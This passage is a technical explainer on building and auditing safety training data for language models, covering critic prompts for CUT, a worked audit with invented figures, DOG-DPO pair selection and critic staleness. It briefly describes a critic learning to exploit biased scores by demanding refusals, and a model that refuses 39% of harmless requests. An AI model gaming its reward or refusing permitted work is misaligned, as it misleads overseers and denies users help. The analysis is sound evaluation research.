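Model judges make it affordable to evaluate thousands of responses each round. GPT-4's two sets of judgments on the UltraFeedback responses showed that the prompt matters as much as the choice of judge. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic model to help train agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as shopping on a simulated website. Its prompt goes further than CUT's annotation prompt by telling the critic to point out only problems and ways to improve, and to leave out strengths, praise and encouragement. If the agent already has a perfect score, the critic must return "none".

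The rest of that prompt would suit CUT badly because it allows at most two brief, high-level suggestions and forbids any reference to specific text in the agent's response. Such suggestions suit an agent that will attempt the whole task again, but "check whether ingredients react before recommending them" gives CUT little help in identifying "vinegar" as the problem. A safety prompt for CUT could keep the ban on praise, ask explicitly about danger, and require the critic to quote the words at fault and explain the harm. Quoting the dangerous phrase is riskier for a self-teacher, because the teacher may copy it.

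### Checking the judgments

When a model revises its response using a critique, the revision may be safer only by luck, so a safer revision doesn't prove that the critique helped. If the model unsafely recommends vinegar in 40% of its answers, it leaves vinegar out of 60% of fresh answers without any critique.

Li and colleagues compared revising an answer using a critique with simply generating a new one. Late in training on the shopping task, a new attempt without a critique raised the average reward by 0.23 points, while a revision guided by a critique raised it by 7.54. On simulated science experiments, the gains were 0.34 and 3.78. The critiques therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement. A safety developer could run the same comparison on unsafe answers, but it would only show whether the critiques help overall, not whether each one identifies the right words.

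For that, the developer needs to apply the stricter screen, which changes only the words a critique identifies and then judges the answer again. People with relevant knowledge should make at least some of these checks. When a model acts as the judge, Xu and colleagues also recommend periodically bringing in human annotators to stop the model's errors from accumulating.

### A worked audit of 1,000 responses

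Suppose a developer samples 1,000 responses to prompts chosen to expose unsafe advice, and a model judges them all. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Responses remaining | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a judgment | 1,000 | |
| Judgment is a critique | 380 | 620 with positive judgments |
| Critique names the words at fault | 240 | 140 vague critiques |
| Second check confirms the fault | 180 | 60 wrong or misplaced critiques |
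| Model also wrote a safe answer to the prompt | 135 | 45 with no safe answer |

CUT could use 180 of the original 1,000 responses as criticised examples. If each correction must also include a safe replacement, as a preference pair does, 135 remain. At that rate, a developer would need about 7,400 judged responses to get 1,000 such corrections.

Some of the removed responses can still be used. The developer could return the 140 vague critiques to the judge and ask for the exact words, or use them with a self-teacher, which can sometimes work out the fault for itself. The 45 prompts with no safe answer probably show a gap in the model's knowledge, so human-written corrections are worth paying for there. The 60 responses whose critiques failed the check should stay out of the training set until someone has judged them again. A response may still be unsafe even if its critique was wrong, and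 treating the response as approved would reinforce any danger the critique missed.

The positive judgments need checking too. If an expert checked a random 100 of the 620 approved responses and found a missed danger in eight, that would suggest about 50 dangerous responses among the 620. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 93. Training with CUT on all 620 would reinforce about 50 dangerous answers while correcting 180. Keeping only 110 of the approved responses would match the share of positive judgments that worked best for Llama 2 Chat, and would still include about nine dangerous ones.

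This audit rechecks 240 critiques and 100 positive judgments, 340 in total. Checking only the critiques would save money, but it would be a mistake because the most damaging errors for CUT are in the answers the judge approved.

### Choosing which prompts and pairs to keep

A model learns little from a prompt whose responses are all about equally good. Saha and colleagues keep a prompt only if the standard deviation of its responses' safety scores or helpfulness scores is above 0.01. For example, four equally helpful responses with safety scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98 have a standard deviation of about 0.004 for safety, so the prompt would be dropped. If one of the responses scored 0.10 instead, the prompt would be kept.

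For each remaining prompt, the method sorts the responses by helpfulness and pairs the most helpful with the least helpful, the second most helpful with the second least, and so on. It keeps a pair if the helpfulness or safety scores differ by more than 0.1. The results cover the method as a whole, so they don't show how much the dropping rule contributed.

The rule also allows pairs in which both responses are dangerous. Four answers that all recommend vinegar would pass if some were more detailed than others. The more helpful response is always labelled as chosen, even if it is less safe. Saha and colleagues compensate with a version of the DPO loss that includes the difference in safety as a separate term, and they give safety 99% of the weight. Training on the same pairs with plain DPO would teach the model to prefer the more detailed recipe. A stricter rule for safety would require at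 least one safe and one unsafe response, and label the safe one as chosen. That would also remove most pairs of two refusals, as filtering by CHES score did.

### Selecting from existing datasets

A developer without the budget to collect new pairs can select from public ones. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, chose 30,000 of the 259,000 pairs (11.6%) in five safety datasets, without any training or judge model. They selected pairs that push the model in different directions.

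One method passes both responses in a pair through a frozen model, averages the hidden embeddings of each, and subtracts the rejected response's average from the chosen one's. This difference approximates the direction in which DPO would move the model. The method then finds the main directions in the largest dataset, along with any that appear only in the smaller datasets, and measures each pair's strength along them.

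To select a set $S$, it tries to maximise

$$\log \det(L_S + \varepsilon I), \qquad L_{ij} = q_i\, q_j\, K_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the overall strength of pair $i$, $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of pairs $i$ and $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. Take two pairs of strength 1 and ignore $\varepsilon$. The determinant is $1 - K^2$, which is 0.99 for a similarity of 0.1 but only 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9. A thousand pairs that all teach the same refusal therefore add little more than a few of them would, while a pair about household chemicals adds something new. The method builds the set one pair at a time, each time adding the pair with the best combination of new coverage and strength.

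The table compares models trained on 30,000 selected pairs, 30,000 random pairs and the whole pool. "Attacks resisted" is an average over several safety tests, and "utility" is the average score on a truthfulness test and a toxic-language test.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B: attacks resisted (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: utility (%) | Gemma 3 1B: attacks resisted (%) | Gemma 3 1B: utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
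| None | 74.6 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 41.0 |
| 30,000 random pairs | 81.1 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 43.5 |
| 30,000 selected pairs | 96.6 | 57.6 | 77.3 | 47.1 |
| All 259,000 pairs | 97.7 | 60.3 | 74.4 | 45.9 |

The selected pairs did nearly as well as the whole pool on the Llama model and slightly better on the Gemma model. Choosing for strength alone did much worse, and on one Llama test it raised the attack success rate from 10.5% to 25.5%. Variety in the data therefore matters a great deal, and a developer who keeps only the pairs with the clearest contrast may lose it.

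Careful selection made less difference for a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Zhang and colleagues trained with a method that updates few parameters. One attack's success rate fell from 81.7% to 6.5% with random pairs and to 0.2% with selected ones. Another's fell from 51.0% to 7.0% with random pairs and to 3.5% with selected ones. Random pairs accounted for most of the improvement in both cases.

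Selection took less than 24 minutes, and selecting then training was more than six times as fast as training on the whole pool. But the method does not check the labels. The pool includes PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmless portion of Anthropic's dataset, where many of the chosen responses are unsafe. The method could treat a pair of chlorine gas recipes, one labeled as preferred, as a valuable new direction. The developer should therefore remove pairs with unsafe chosen responses before selecting for variety.

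### Training and testing

The form of the data largely determines the method. Confirmed critiques that mark where the problem is suit CUT, pairs of one safe and one unsafe response suit DPO or one of its repaired versions, and vague but accurate critiques work better with a self-teacher. Measuring the teacher flip rate before any training gives an easy indication of whether a general safety instruction might be enough.

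Measuring only the attack success rate can make a bad training set look good, because a model that refuses too many harmless requests can still score well. Zhang and colleagues also tested a selection method that uses a trial run of DPO to filter out unstable examples. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the selected examples had an attack success rate of zero on three tests but refused 39% of the harmless requests in one of them. The developer should therefore set aside both harmful and harmless prompts before collecting any training data, and test on them after every round.

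### How many rounds to run

Xu and colleagues ran CUT for five rounds on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. In each round the model answered 1,000 new instructions, GPT-4 judged the answers, and CUT trained the model on the judgments. The table gives the results on two tests, neither of which measures harm. The figures come from the later version of the paper, and the single run on Shepherd's 1,317 existing judgments is included for comparison.

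| Training | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.44 | 81.09 |
| Shepherd judgments, one run | 52.58 | 90.73 |
| Round 1 | 50.56 | 89.75 |
| Round 2 | 51.67 | 90.23 |
| Round 3 | 52.69 | 91.04 |
| Round 4 | 52.56 | 91.68 |
| Round 5 | 52.96 | 90.68 |

The first round produced more than four fifths of the total gain on AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues write that it also beat the Shepherd run, and take this as evidence that judgments of a model's own responses work better. But in their figures, the first round scored below the Shepherd run on both tests. Training on judgments of the model's own responses overtook Shepherd only in the third round, after 3,000 judgments. The runs also differ in who wrote the judgments (people for Shepherd, GPT-4 for the others), so the comparison doesn't settle whether on-policy data is better for CUT.

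The two proposed explanations for the drop in the fifth round call for different remedies. A better judge would fix errors in GPT-4's judgments, but gaps in the model's knowledge of areas such as mathematics and science require examples that contain the missing facts. The drop also may not reflect a real decline, since one point on AlpacaEval is about eight of its 805 comparisons and the TruthfulQA score rose in the same round.

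New rounds can also introduce new faults. The original model invented a file name when asked about the output of some document code. The first round fixed this but added a different mistake, which remained until the fourth round. Checking only for the old fault would have missed the new one, so each round needs judgments of fresh responses.

### Keeping the critic up to date

A critic can become less useful as the model improves. Li and colleagues examined failed attempts from early, middle and late in an agent's training and found that the main causes of failure changed. When they trained the critic alongside the agent, the critic's advice changed too. On the shopping task, the share of critiques that gave general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%.

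They then froze the critic and kept everything else the same. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-4B on four kinds of task.

| Training | Shopping | Household tasks | Science experiments | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| With a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| With an updated critic | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

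On household tasks and science experiments, the frozen critic was worse than no critic. Staleness alone doesn't explain the gap, because the frozen critic also got no practice at writing useful critiques. But on the shopping task, the frozen critic did well at first and fell behind only later, as one would expect if its advice were going out of date.

Li and colleagues train the critic by rewarding it for how much the agent improves after reading its critique. If the score is $s_o$ before the critique and $s_r$ after it, with 1 as the maximum, the reward is

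$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the critic receives a reward of about 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 and about 0.29 for one from 0.90 to 0.95. This gives it a stronger incentive to find the small faults that remain in nearly perfect work. Replacing this reward with the plain difference in scores lowered performance by 3.3 points on shopping and 4.3 on science experiments. A similar reward could suit safety, where the last few dangerous answers are the hardest to find and still matter.

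The whole method made training 11% to 25% slower than reinforcement learning without a critic. Nearly all the extra time went into the agent's revised attempts, so updating the critic added little. The greater risk comes from training the agent and the critic on the same scores. Li and colleagues warn that if those scores are biased, the critic may learn to exploit the bias instead of finding real faults. For example, a safety classifier that gives its highest scores to refusals would reward a critic for demanding refusals, even when the user only asked how to clean a bathroom.

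A strong general-purpose model may not need retraining to serve as the critic, because it can recognise many kinds of fault from the start. GPT-4 was the critic in all five rounds of CUT, and the AlpacaEval score kept rising through the fourth. Repeating the audit on a smaller sample each round would show whether the critic remains reliable as the model improves. If the share of critiques that pass the second check falls, or experts find more dangers in the approved answers, the critic needs updating or replacing. If both stay steady and the critic finds fewer faults, the prompts have probably become too easy for the model, and the next round should begin with a search for harder ones.
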